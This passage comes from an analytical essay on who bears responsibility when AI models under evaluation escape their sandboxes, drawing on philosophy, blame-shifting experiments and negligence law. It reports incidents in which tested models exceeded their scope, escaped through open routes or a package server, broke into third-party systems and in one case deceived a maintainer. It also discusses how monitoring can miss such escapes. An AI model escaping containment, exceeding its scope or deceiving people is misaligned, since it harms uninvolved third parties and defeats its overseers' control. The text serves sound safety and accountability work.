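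The choice of variables can matter just as much. The invented case covers only the three missed checks and leaves out how the route came to be open. If the vendor opened it and could have left it closed, the model should include that option as one certain to prevent the harm. The vendor's share then rises from 0.195 to 0.39, the largest of the three, while the lab's falls to 0.33 and the monitor's to 0.28. A vendor would prefer the first model and a lab the second. Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model and regards this as a strength, because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. Anyone presenting such a calculation should therefore publish the model along with the scores.

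Friedenberg and Halpern also simplify time by allowing each party only one action, whereas OpenAI had several chances to intervene between May and July and knew more each time. Later work, such as *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), deals with decisions made in sequence. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes uncertainty about outcomes that develop over time. These models are more realistic, but they need more estimates, which the parties can dispute.

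Omissions cause the most trouble, because there is no natural limit to the number of people who failed to prevent a harm. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats a sick boy named Billy. Any of them could have treated him, but only one was assigned to him. If the model includes all 100, the basic definition makes every one of them a cause. In the clinic case, a researcher at a rival lab might have noticed the open route and reported it. Adding that researcher to the model, with a 0.9 chance of preventing the harm, lowers the lab's Shapley share from 0.435 to 0.30, although the lab did nothing differently.

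Halpern addresses this by ranking situations by how normal they are. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and not other doctors' patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. He admits that this may give the modeller too much freedom, but points out that normality is not arbitrary, because it depends on how often things happen, on moral rules and on conventions. The terms of a contract can also set the norm.

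This would exclude the researcher at the rival lab and include a monitor hired to watch the run. It helps much less when a contract provides for "review of logs" without naming a reviewer, as in the original parcel-company case. Someone has to decide whose job it was to read the logs before anyone can calculate a score for the failure to read them.

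## Duties to prevent the next incident

Deciding who must read the logs is easier before a test than after a break-in, when every candidate has a reason to decline. Deciding beforehand means assigning forward-looking responsibility. Much of the best thinking about such responsibility comes from political philosophers writing about poverty and bad working conditions, so some of it fits AI tests only loosely.

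### Duties without a culprit

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young developed her view of responsibility by thinking about sweatshops. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes the long chain of importers, exporters, contractors and subcontractors that brings clothes to the shops. One American retailer had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. We can blame a factory owner who breaks labour law, but he will say that his competitors and buyers leave him little choice, and the shoppers never meet the workers. Young calls it structural injustice when many people, pursuing their own aims within accepted rules, together put whole groups at risk of domination or deprivation.

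Under what Young calls the liability model, the usual way to assign responsibility, people are responsible for harm they caused voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. Young keeps this model for the factory owner and adds a "social connection model" for everyone else. In this second model, people whose actions contribute to an unjust process share a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame. Finding one party guilty does not release the others. Liability usually concerns a finished event, such as an oil spill, while the shared duty concerns a process that is still going on. People can fulfill this duty only by acting together.

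The testing incidents of 2026 are not structural injustices in this sense, because they involved few organisations and we can trace most of the failures to one or two of them. Liability may also reach further than Young thought. In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald would extend it to indirect harms that a party could reasonably have foreseen and could have avoided without great sacrifice. The harm from the unchecked internet connection easily meets that standard.

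Young's model is more useful for questioning accepted practice. Under the liability model, fault is a departure from that practice, so a lab that switches off its filters and relies on a vendor's sandbox looks careful enough if all labs do the same. Young would ask whether the practice itself is acceptable. Irregular says that its evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours and run at least thousands of simulations. A vendor that insisted on another day of checks might lose work to a faster one, much as Young's factory owners fear being undersold. If so, a single lab that allowed more time would help only its own tests, while the vendor's main customers together could change the schedule for everyone.

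Young's essay leaves open how much each participant has to do. Her book *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, after her death, gives four grounds for assigning more of the shared duty to some people than to others. Risse (2011), in a review with the same title, summarises them as power over the problem, privilege (which makes it easier to change one's habits), interest in seeing the problem solved, and collective ability (the ability to bring about change with others).

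Interest is the strangest of the four, because it gives duties to the victims. Young thought that sweatshop workers should help to organise against their conditions, partly because they know most about them. A veterinary clinic that has never heard of AI testing can hardly have a duty to make it safer, but its interest gives it a claim to be consulted. Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, warns that people who take responsibility for others without asking them can do damage, and cites a 1990s ban on child labour that pushed some children into sex work or more dangerous workplaces. Labs could make a similar but much smaller mistake if they design warnings for third parties without consulting any of the companies their models have broken into.

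In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) agrees with critics that the four grounds are vague and that the powerful and privileged often have little interest in change. Fossil fuel exporters are the obvious example. The conflict is milder for AI labs because, although slower tests delay releases, a break-in damages customers' trust and attracts politicians' attention.

### Miller's connections and Goodin's principle

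The British political philosopher David Miller starts with people who need help and asks who has a special obligation to put things right, which he calls remedial responsibility. He wants an answer because he thinks it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. Brooks quotes this reason but finds Miller's procedure flawed. The veterinary clinic needs its booking system back whether or not the lab and the vendor agree about fault.

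Collins (2016), in *Distributing states' duties*, sets out connections of the kind Miller uses to single someone out:

- causal responsibility, where a party contributed to the situation in a merely causal way;
- outcome responsibility, where the situation counts as the party's doing, though it may not be to blame;
- moral responsibility, where it is to blame;
- capacity, where it is especially able to help;
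- benefit, where it gains from the situation;
- community, where it has a relationship with the person who needs help, such as shared membership of a group.

Miller does not rank these connections, so he leaves room for disagreement when they point to different parties. Even capacity alone can point to two parties. In a passage that Ballivian (2019) quotes in *The Capacity to Aid*, Miller notes that capacity combines how effectively someone can act with how great a burden acting would place on them. The strongest swimmer on a beach seems the natural person to rescue a drowning child, but might also be the one for whom the water is most dangerous. In an AI test, a developer may be best able to recognise odd behaviour in its own model, while the vendor can monitor the network more cheaply because the traffic already passes through its equipment.

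Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, tries to derive our special duties from a single idea. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post on his 1985 book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, we have special responsibilities to protect people to the extent that they are vulnerable to our choices or depend on them. *Protecting the Vulnerable* argues that these duties extend well beyond the people we have made promises to or have contracts with. Goodin's account fits testing incidents better than anything in Young or Miller, because the affected third parties had agreed to nothing and depended entirely on people they had never heard of.

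The clinic is vulnerable to the lab, the vendor and anyone else who could have closed the connection, so its vulnerability alone does not determine how to divide the work among them. The other grounds help with that.

| | Contribution and fault | Benefit | Capacity and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Trains the model and often writes the prompt | Learns what it needs to know before a release | Has money and monitoring tools, and can cut off the model |
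| Vendor | Builds the environment | Earns a fee | Controls the network, but works to its customers' deadlines |
| Institute running its own test | Chooses the set-up and runs it | Little private gain, since it tests for the public | Controls the test, but not how the model was trained |
| Benchmark author | Writes tasks that others choose to run | Mostly reputation | Can correct a faulty task once for every user |

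Every ground for assigning these duties applies to a lab, so it is hard for a lab to argue that prevention is mainly someone else's job. The grounds conflict more for a vendor. It has the best control over the sandbox but may have much less say over the schedule, so it would be unfair to expect slow checks from it when its customers refuse to wait for them. It can still decline to run a test it cannot make safe in the time allowed.

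AISI gained little for itself from the test that went wrong, and everyone benefits if a public body finds a dangerous model before criminals do. That might be a reason for the public to pay for better monitoring, but it does not reduce AISI's duty to provide it. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was as vulnerable to a test run for the public good as to a commercial one.

Benchmark authors are the clearest case of people who have a duty without being at fault. ExploitGym's authors did little that deserves blame, but they can mark the doubtful tasks in the published version, which would spare every later user from finding them separately. They therefore have a fairly strong duty to do so now, and each new report of a model misbehaving when it cannot solve a task strengthens that duty.

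### What fear of blame conceals

Suppose the vendor's engineer remembers, a day after the break-in, that she left a route to the internet open for software updates. She may have left the same route open in five other exercises. If she expects to lose her job, she has a good reason to close the routes without telling anyone. The vendor would then never learn that its procedures allow this mistake, and another engineer could repeat it.

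This is the main argument for the blameless postmortem, and American aviation offers some support for it. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

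Safety engineers often prefer the term "just culture", which Ryan and colleagues describe as the basis of good safety practice. An organisation with a just culture encourages people to report incidents without fear of blame, and it can then also encourage them to take responsibility. The psychologist James Reason, who did much to popularise the idea, insisted that staff must also know where acceptable conduct ends. For example, an engineer who forgets a setting needs a better checklist, but the organisation should not excuse one who disables an annoying alarm while knowing what it protects.

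For a testing incident, a just culture seems better than a review that ignores fault. It protects the engineer who speaks up but still lets investigators ask why a manager restarted a dangerous test. Investigators can describe decisions by role without publishing anyone's name. For example, they can report that an on-call responder advised continuing and had no written rule for stopping. Describing decisions this way would also meet Thompson's demand that reformers find out who decided what.

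Companies have a weaker claim to this protection than their employees do. The case for protecting a frightened engineer is that she has little power and a great deal to lose, which is seldom true of her employer. A company can take legal advice, choose its words and wait for a convenient date. It may also keep quiet because it fears blame, as Google perhaps did until September, and a regulator could reasonably count prompt disclosure in its favour.

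### Nussbaum's objection

Young goes further than the safety engineers, because she wants to keep blame out of shared responsibility altogether. She argues that people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, which is easy when others are also responsible. The exchanges between Irregular and its customers fit that description well.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thinks this is wrong. In a passage quoted in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions* (Smyth, 2021), she argues that someone who ought to take up a responsibility and does not is guilty of neglecting it once the time for acting has passed. If neglect never leads to guilt, people also have little reason to take up the duty. A lab could promise better isolation each year, fail to provide it, and never be guilty of the failure because a new duty would replace the old one.

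Smyth defends Young's logic. The sentence "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction, and Young can likewise define a kind of responsibility that always concerns the present and the future. But Smyth objects that human beings could not live by it. Kind homeowners who are told that they help to make housing unaffordable will probably feel guilty, even if they are also told that nobody blames them. Guilt and shame are also much of what motivates people to act. Young allows us to criticise those who do nothing, but Smyth sees no psychological difference between such criticism and blame.

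The best reply requires giving up part of Young's position. Beck distinguishes being connected to a problem from failing to do anything about it. We should not blame people merely for taking part in a structure they cannot avoid, but we can blame them later if they ignore reasonable demands to help change it. Beck adds that duties to change society are usually so open-ended that we cannot fault someone for omitting one particular step, although we can fault them for doing nothing or too little.

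This reply is easier to apply to AI testing because many of the duties are specific. For example, it is a question of fact whether someone confirmed at a given time that the sandbox could not reach the internet. If Anthropic neglects the fixes that it promised to approach "as if the responsibility were ours alone", that neglect is a new fault, and Anthropic cannot excuse it by pointing to the words "as if".

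Nussbaum's objection requires that neglecting a duty be a wrong, but not that every such wrong be punished, so a just culture can accept it too. An engineer who forgot a check and says so should keep her job, but she can still regret the omission and owe her colleagues an explanation.

Smyth lists several ways that, according to Young, people avoid their share of a common duty. One is to say "not my job", meaning that others are better placed to act. Sometimes this is true, since capacity is a real ground for assigning duties. Writing down whose job it is stops people from using this as an excuse.

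### Eight tasks for one test

If the lab and the vendor from the parcel-company case wanted to run their test again, they could divide the work like this, with a named person in each role.

| Task | Who must do it | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation | The lab's test lead | Capacity: the check is quick, and the test lead can refuse to start |
| Confirm that the exercise can be solved | The vendor's exercise designer | Causation: an impossible task can push a model out of bounds |
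| State the scope | The lab's prompt writer | Outcome responsibility: the model acts on these instructions |
| Watch the run live | The lab's run monitor | Benefit: the lab gets the result, so it should pay for the costliest safeguard |
| Stop the run | The lab's run monitor | Power: the monitor can cut off the model at once |
| Warn third parties | The lab's incident lead | Vulnerability: people cannot protect themselves from an intrusion they do not know about |
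| Keep the transcripts | The lab's records keeper, who works outside the test team | Collective ability: several organisations may need them to work out what happened |
| Repair the damage | The lab's incident lead, with a budget | Causation: the lab's model did the damage |

**Isolation.** The vendor's engineer still has to build a sealed sandbox. Just before the run, the test lead has to separately try to reach an outside address from inside it, and refuse to start if the attempt succeeds. If only the engineer checked, the mistaken belief that led her to leave a route open might also lead her to skip testing it. If a test needs the internet, the test lead confirms that the model can reach only the approved addresses. Barry and Macdonald distinguish how stringent a duty is, meaning how hard it is to justify ignoring, from how much it demands, and this duty is very stringent but demands almost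 nothing.

The designer should confirm that the exercise can be solved by completing it herself by the intended route, in the final environment and with the final prompt, because a late edit can break a task that used to work. She should also look up every fictional name again, in case someone has since registered it. If the task comes from a public benchmark, the benchmark's author should mark known faults, but the designer still has to try the task.

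The prompt writer sets the test's scope by listing what the model may attack and forbidding everything else, and also gives the model a working way to report that the task is broken. This takes a few sentences. The replay experiments suggest that a model may disregard a limit it read much earlier, so live monitoring is still needed even when the scope is clear.

Watching the test is the most demanding task, since a run can last all day and the logs are full of attacks that are supposed to be there. The vendor can make it easier by listing the addresses that belong to the exercise. The monitor then needs an alarm for traffic to any other address, which is simpler than judging whether each attack is legitimate. Such an alarm would have caught a model attacking a real company's website directly. It might miss a model that escaped through a permitted service, as OpenAI's agents did through the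 package server, so someone also has to follow what the model is doing. Tools for this are improving. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their reading of it against the transcript.

A lab that lacks good enough monitoring may still have a duty to develop it. Barry and Macdonald argue that responsibility can include building the capacity to understand and monitor the consequences of one's actions. If duties depended only on existing capacity, a party could escape them by staying incapable. Anthropic built effective live monitors within weeks once it made them a priority.

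The monitor must be able to stop a run without asking permission, and should not be penalized for a false alarm. Anyone else who sees something wrong should also be allowed to stop it. The test lead should decide whether to restart and write down why, so that the reason is on record if the agents get out again.

The incident lead has the transcript, so she can tell the clinic what the model read, changed or left behind. The vendor also has a duty to warn its other customers, because only the vendor knows who else uses the same environment.

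**Transcripts.** Anthropic learned in August of a break-in from January. A lab that deleted its transcripts after three months would never have found it, so a year seems a sensible minimum for keeping them. Irregular adds that organisations should agree beforehand how to share transcripts as evidence, which makes sense because transcripts can contain trade secrets and strangers' personal data.

The lab should help the clinic and pay its immediate costs before anyone establishes who was at fault. It can recover part of the money from the vendor later. Fault is a better basis than causation for deciding who finally pays, but it takes much longer to establish, and the clinic should not have to wait.

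The lab has seven of the eight tasks, but the vendor still has to build the sandbox properly. If the test lead finds an open route, the failed check records the vendor's mistake. The division of tasks would change with the parties. For example, a lab that hires a vendor to watch its runs could give the vendor's monitor the power to stop them.

### Two owners, or none

Giving the same task to two people can be less safe than giving it to one if each relies on the other. Suppose one careful person finds an open connection 90% of the time. Two equally careful people who work independently would both miss it only 1% of the time. But if each looks less closely because the other is also checking, and so finds it only half the time, they both miss it 25% of the time, compared with 10% for one careful person. Two checks help only if each person does the whole job as though nobody else will. The simplest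 way to encourage that is to give them different jobs, such as having the vendor's engineer seal the sandbox and the lab's test lead try to get out of it.

Many people can safely have the power to stop a run, because it takes only one of them to stop it and an unnecessary stop does little harm. But the duty to watch for reasons to stop needs a single owner. If the lab and the vendor both have that duty, each may take the other's silence as a sign that all is well.

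A task with no owner often looks as if it has one. The contract in the original parcel-company case provided for "review of logs", a phrase that could reassure both companies. A blank space next to "watch the run live" would have been safer, because somebody would probably have asked about it. The two companies could therefore agree not to start a run until every task has a named owner who has confirmed the assignment.

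Naming who is responsible for a task does not ensure that it is done at the right time. Ryan and colleagues draw on an older method in which analysts take each responsibility and ask what would happen if it were carried out early, late or never. If the test lead checks the isolation on Monday and an engineer opens a network route on Tuesday, the check was too early to catch the change. If a warning reaches the clinic seven months later, the clinic cannot change a stolen password in time.

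A public institute that runs a test without a vendor would take over all eight tasks, but only the developer can tell it how the model has behaved in other people's tests. If nobody at Anthropic had the job of warning evaluators such as AISI about Mythos 5 in late July, then a ninth task had no owner. The developer's incident lead should have that task, because the lead has the capacity to do it, and should give the warning within hours.

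Some duties extend beyond any single test. Beck distinguishes interactional responsibility, for how we treat people directly, from structural responsibility, for changing the conditions under which everyone acts. He holds that fulfilling one does not release us from the other. A lab could complete all eight tasks and still belong to an industry in which vendors have two or three days for a test and competitors learn of each other's break-ins from the news. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice, and in October AISI set out how it would work with industry on technical practices for frontier AI. Neither organisation can change the deadlines alone. The labs set their own release dates and pay for many of the tests, so they should act first, on Young's grounds of power and collective ability.

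## Experiments and interviews: how people shift and divide blame

The advice to give each task a single owner is based on the assumption that people do less when they think others share the duty. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1960s, and economists have tested whether people hand decisions to others partly to escape blame. These studies can show how people feel and assign blame, but judging whether they assign it fairly requires moral standards, such as Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame.

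### Feeling less responsible in company

Barleben and O’Mahony’s *Bystander Effect* traces this research to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in the 1960s. People believed at the time that her neighbours had heard her cries for help and done nothing.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let students overhear what seemed to be another participant having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed nobody else could hear it, and others believed one or four other people could. Those who thought others could hear it felt less responsible and were slower to report it, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. According to the introductory text *Bystander apathy*, 85% of students responded when they thought they were the only listener, compared with 31% when they thought there were four others.

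If five listeners each help 31% of the time and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. The victim is then no safer with five listeners than with one. The same could happen when several people share the job of reading a test's logs.

Later research supports the bystander effect but finds that it has limits. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a modest effect, which was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders knew one another. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Somebody was more likely to help when more people were present.

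Diffusion of responsibility could be fairly strong among people who read logs, because a strange entry is less alarming than a street fight and the reader can't see whether a colleague has noticed it too. But colleagues are not strangers and can ask each other. Diffusion of responsibility may help explain why early warnings at OpenAI did not reach the leaders who could have acted on them, but unclear reporting rules would explain it equally well.

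### Handing over the decision

A lab that hires a vendor also hands over some of the decisions. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied how delegation affects blame. Students in Zurich played for money in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also pass the choice to the second, who then had to choose. One of the other two players, picked at random, could then give up one point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

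First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 points, while the second player lost 3.96. Many first players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when the others could punish them, compared with only 17% in a version without punishment. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, and it became more common over time in a version with ten rounds. The punishers did not become harsher toward delegators as they gained experience.

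These results do not show that the delegators deserved so little blame. They lost 1.31 points if the second player was unfair but only 0.24 if that player was fair, even though they had done the same thing. The difference was due to luck, much like the difference between Feinberg's drunk drivers.

The game's rules may also have exaggerated the shift. When the first player chose unfairly, 19 of 71 punishers took no points from either of the first two players, so the rest used almost all of their seven points on average. Punishers who had used all seven could punish the second player more only by punishing the first player less. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whom people punish most than of how innocent they think the delegator is.

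In another version, the first player could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Delegators then lost 2.98 points after an unfair result, more than twice as much as when they had delegated to a person. This could affect how people respond when a lab blames its model. If they think of the model as a kind of die, blaming it will help the lab less than blaming a vendor would, but the excuse may work better than it should if they think the model makes choices.

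A vendor may also attract blame for decisions it had little power over. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports an experiment in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Delegating the choice still reduced the delegator's punishment and increased the intermediary's. A vendor working to a customer's deadline has more freedom than this intermediary, but it still has reason to record who set the deadline.

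Delegation does not always protect the person who delegates. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott let decision makers announce an unfair split themselves or through a spokesperson. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement, because of how the spokesperson delivered it. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) adds that people judge those who carry out a decision less in moral terms than those who made it. This fits Bartling and Fischbacher's result, because their second player made the decision. A lab may therefore find it harder to shift blame to its vendor if it dictates every detail of a test than if it leaves the details to the vendor.

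### When the leniency fades

In 2005, the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation. Merck kept making the drugs, but Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) modeled a series of experiments on this case in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*.

In the first experiment, 150 people read about an invented company with a drug that cost $3 a pill. Some read that the company had raised the price to $9, and they rated its conduct 6.85 on average, on a scale from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10. Others read that it had sold the drug to a smaller company, which then charged $15. They rated the first company's conduct only 5.05, although patients ended up worse off. But people who saw both cases together thought the sale was worse. The same reversal occurred with stories about contaminated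 land and a polluting power plant.

To find out why people were lenient, Paharia and colleagues kept the final price at $9 and varied what the first company knew and controlled. In one experiment, 518 people each rated one version of the story, and in another, 43 people rated all four.

| What the first company did | Rated alone | Rated beside the others |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
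| Sold the drug to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold it knowing that the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired a company, under contract, to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

The contract in the last row resembles a lab's contract with a vendor, although labs do not hire vendors to cause harm. People who saw only that version were still somewhat more lenient than those who read that the company had raised the price itself. People who could compare the versions were lenient only when it was unclear whether the first company had known about or controlled the price rise. That distinction seems sensible, because ignorance and lack of control can be real excuses.

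Another experiment suggests that people often fail to ask why a company acts through someone else. Participants rated the company 5.42 if they had to consider whether it had sold the drug to avoid bad press before giving their rating, and 4.40 if they considered this only afterwards.

Paharia and colleagues call the leniency a bias. They recognise that judging cases side by side is not necessarily better, since the comparison can distract people from something important. Their best argument is that some of the leniency remained after they removed its two most plausible justifications, ignorance and lack of control. The ratings alone cannot establish that this is a bias, because that also depends on which excuses are good ones, but their view on that is reasonable.

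The size of the effect is less certain. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated an older experiment on a related effect, the preference for harm that is a by-product of an action over harm done directly. The study found this preference among both 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans, but it was weaker than in the original. The study did not test harm done through another person or company. Ratings of short invented stories may also be a poor guide to how people react to real break-ins.

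### Dividing blame within a team

People may also have to divide blame among several parties that all made mistakes. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 participants count triangles in complicated diagrams as part of a team with three computer players. After each of ten rounds, the participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible every player was for the team's win or loss.

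The rules for winning differed. Some teams lost if their errors added up to more than six. Others lost if any player was off by more than two, and others won if even one player was exactly right. Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three possible ways of assigning responsibility:

- in proportion to the size of each player's error;
- only to players who could have changed the result on their own;
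- by Chockler and Halpern's measure, which also counts players who could have changed the result if others had acted differently.

Suppose a team loses if anyone is off by more than two, and John is off by four and Toby by three. Neither could have saved the team alone, so the second method assigns no responsibility to either. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each half the maximum responsibility. This measure matched the participants' ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the size of the errors and 0.46 for the second method. It fit best for 52 of the 69 participants, and the size of the errors fit best for the other 17.

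This suggests that people would not fully excuse a lab that left a route to the internet open just because its vendor had left another one open. It does not show that this judgment would be right, and the game left out much of what people normally consider when they blame someone. Most of the players were computers, nobody intended any harm, and the participants knew exactly how each error affected the result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado expect people who do not know the rules to judge at first by the size of each error. The public seldom knows how a lab and its vendor divided the work, so it may blame whichever company made the most visible mistake.

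Relations between team members also affect blame. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, found that people blame a player more when a teammate succeeds and the team needed both of them to succeed than when the successful teammate was a possible substitute. For example, if a sandbox is sealed only when the lab and the vendor each close their own routes, people would probably blame a vendor that left its route open more if the lab had closed its own.

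### What engineers regard as their job

The experiments put people into artificial situations for an hour or so, while interviews can show how engineers think about responsibility in jobs they have held for years. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. Most recognised that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was the job of someone else, usually at another point in the supply chain.

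Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody needs to understand every part in detail. One person working on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes become gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation benchmarks and demonstrations took only limited responsibility for the software he had used and thought "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a company with defence customers was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

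The interviewees often used the passive voice to describe decisions they could have made differently. Widder and Nafus thought the interviewees were stating what they saw as facts, not trying to excuse themselves. Irregular's use of the passive voice about the open connection may also reflect how its engineers see their work, although a company has more time to choose its words than someone in an interview.

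The developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but placed the main responsibility on users. They thought of harm mainly as physical, which would exclude most of what happened in the 2026 tests. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where poor record-keeping makes it hard to trace a failure or find who could correct it.

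But modular work does not make engineers indifferent. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviewees worried about their own reputations or found it hard to explain their work to friends. One watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and realised the proposed system would flag them for taking breaks. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. She had seen the people the system would affect, whereas an engineer who configures a sandbox for a fictional parcel company never does.

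Widder and Nafus recruited partly through existing contacts, and all but one of the interviewees were men. The interviews took place well before the 2026 incidents and mostly concerned matters such as bias and misuse, so they cannot show what Irregular's or Anthropic's staff believed. But they make it more plausible that two companies could each sincerely regard the same check as the other's job.

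The remedies Widder and Nafus discuss include defining each person's part more clearly and strengthening the connections between companies, for example by having customers routinely question suppliers and write duties into contracts. They also consider giving up modular work altogether and building software with the people it affects. For AI tests, the first two remedies seem more practical, because third parties cannot help design a test when nobody knows in advance whom it will affect.

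### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Labs increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, and these agents can also leave a problem for someone else to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

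With teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than with a single copy. For two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. But in a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all five models, at three points. A lab therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

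Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the run transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference in safety between single agents and teams. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so neither figure proves that diffusion of responsibility caused the difference.

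The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average improvement in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
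| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, no matter who wrote it. Having a safety lead worked very well in the sepsis task but hardly at all in the news task, and combining the lead with the document was more reliable. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't either.

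The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test the program more often. In the sepsis task, more caution always looks safer because a program that treats every patient misses nobody. The results come from one company's models. They show that the agents did less in a team than they would have done alone, but not that they felt less responsible.

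A safety lead would also be risky in a hacking test. Agents in the sepsis teams overlooked harm partly because they kept to their assigned tasks, which is what an evaluator wants from a model attacking a simulated company. An agent with permission to fix anything it considered unsafe might go beyond the scope of the test to do so. It would be safer to use a safety lead among agents that review transcripts, where someone has to make sure the search covers every run. Anthropic's agents missed a whole batch in July, although that may have had nothing to do with diffusion of responsibility.

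### What this means for a lab that outsources a risky test

Labs have good reasons to hire vendors, but they may also benefit because people judge harm more leniently when it is done through someone else. A lab could guard against this by asking whether it would run the same test itself, with the same checks and deadline and under its own name. If it would not, the vendor is probably protecting the lab's reputation more than it protects anyone outside the test. Journalists and investigators can similarly compare an outsourced test with one that a lab ran itself, such as OpenAI's, by asking what each lab knew and controlled.

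The leniency toward a lab also may not last. It depends partly on people not knowing what the lab knew and controlled, and a contract or an engineer's message can reveal both. Meta blamed Irregular, but a senator still questioned Meta about its own safeguards.

Finally, a lab needs someone responsible for the test as a whole. If the lab and vendor in the parcel-company case gave each of the eight tasks an owner, each owner could do their own task and assume that the rest was safe. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest giving one person authority over all eight tasks, including the vendor's, although evidence from AI agents is only a rough guide to how people behave. The test lead is the obvious choice because they can already refuse to start a run.

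## What law and contracts assign to each party

A lab and a vendor can agree on who does what in a test, but their agreement gives little help to people the model harms. Suppose the veterinary clinic from the parcel-company case lost $99,000 when the model entered its booking system, and wants the money back. The clinic has no contract with anyone involved, so it has to rely on the general law of civil wrongs, which varies from place to place. English and Californian law are useful examples because AISI is British and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California.

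### Negligence towards a stranger

An injured party can bring a negligence claim even if it has never dealt with the defendant. It must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932, English courts have recognised duties to strangers whom a person's carelessness could foreseeably injure, and American courts start from a similar principle.

Breach may be the easiest part for the clinic to prove, since a short connection test would have exposed the open route. A lab could be in breach even if no other lab ran such a test. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an American appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

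Foreseeability is harder to prove. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them. But a claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him. The workmen's employer was liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. OpenAI could similarly be liable for an escape through an unknown software flaw if an escape of some kind was foreseeable.

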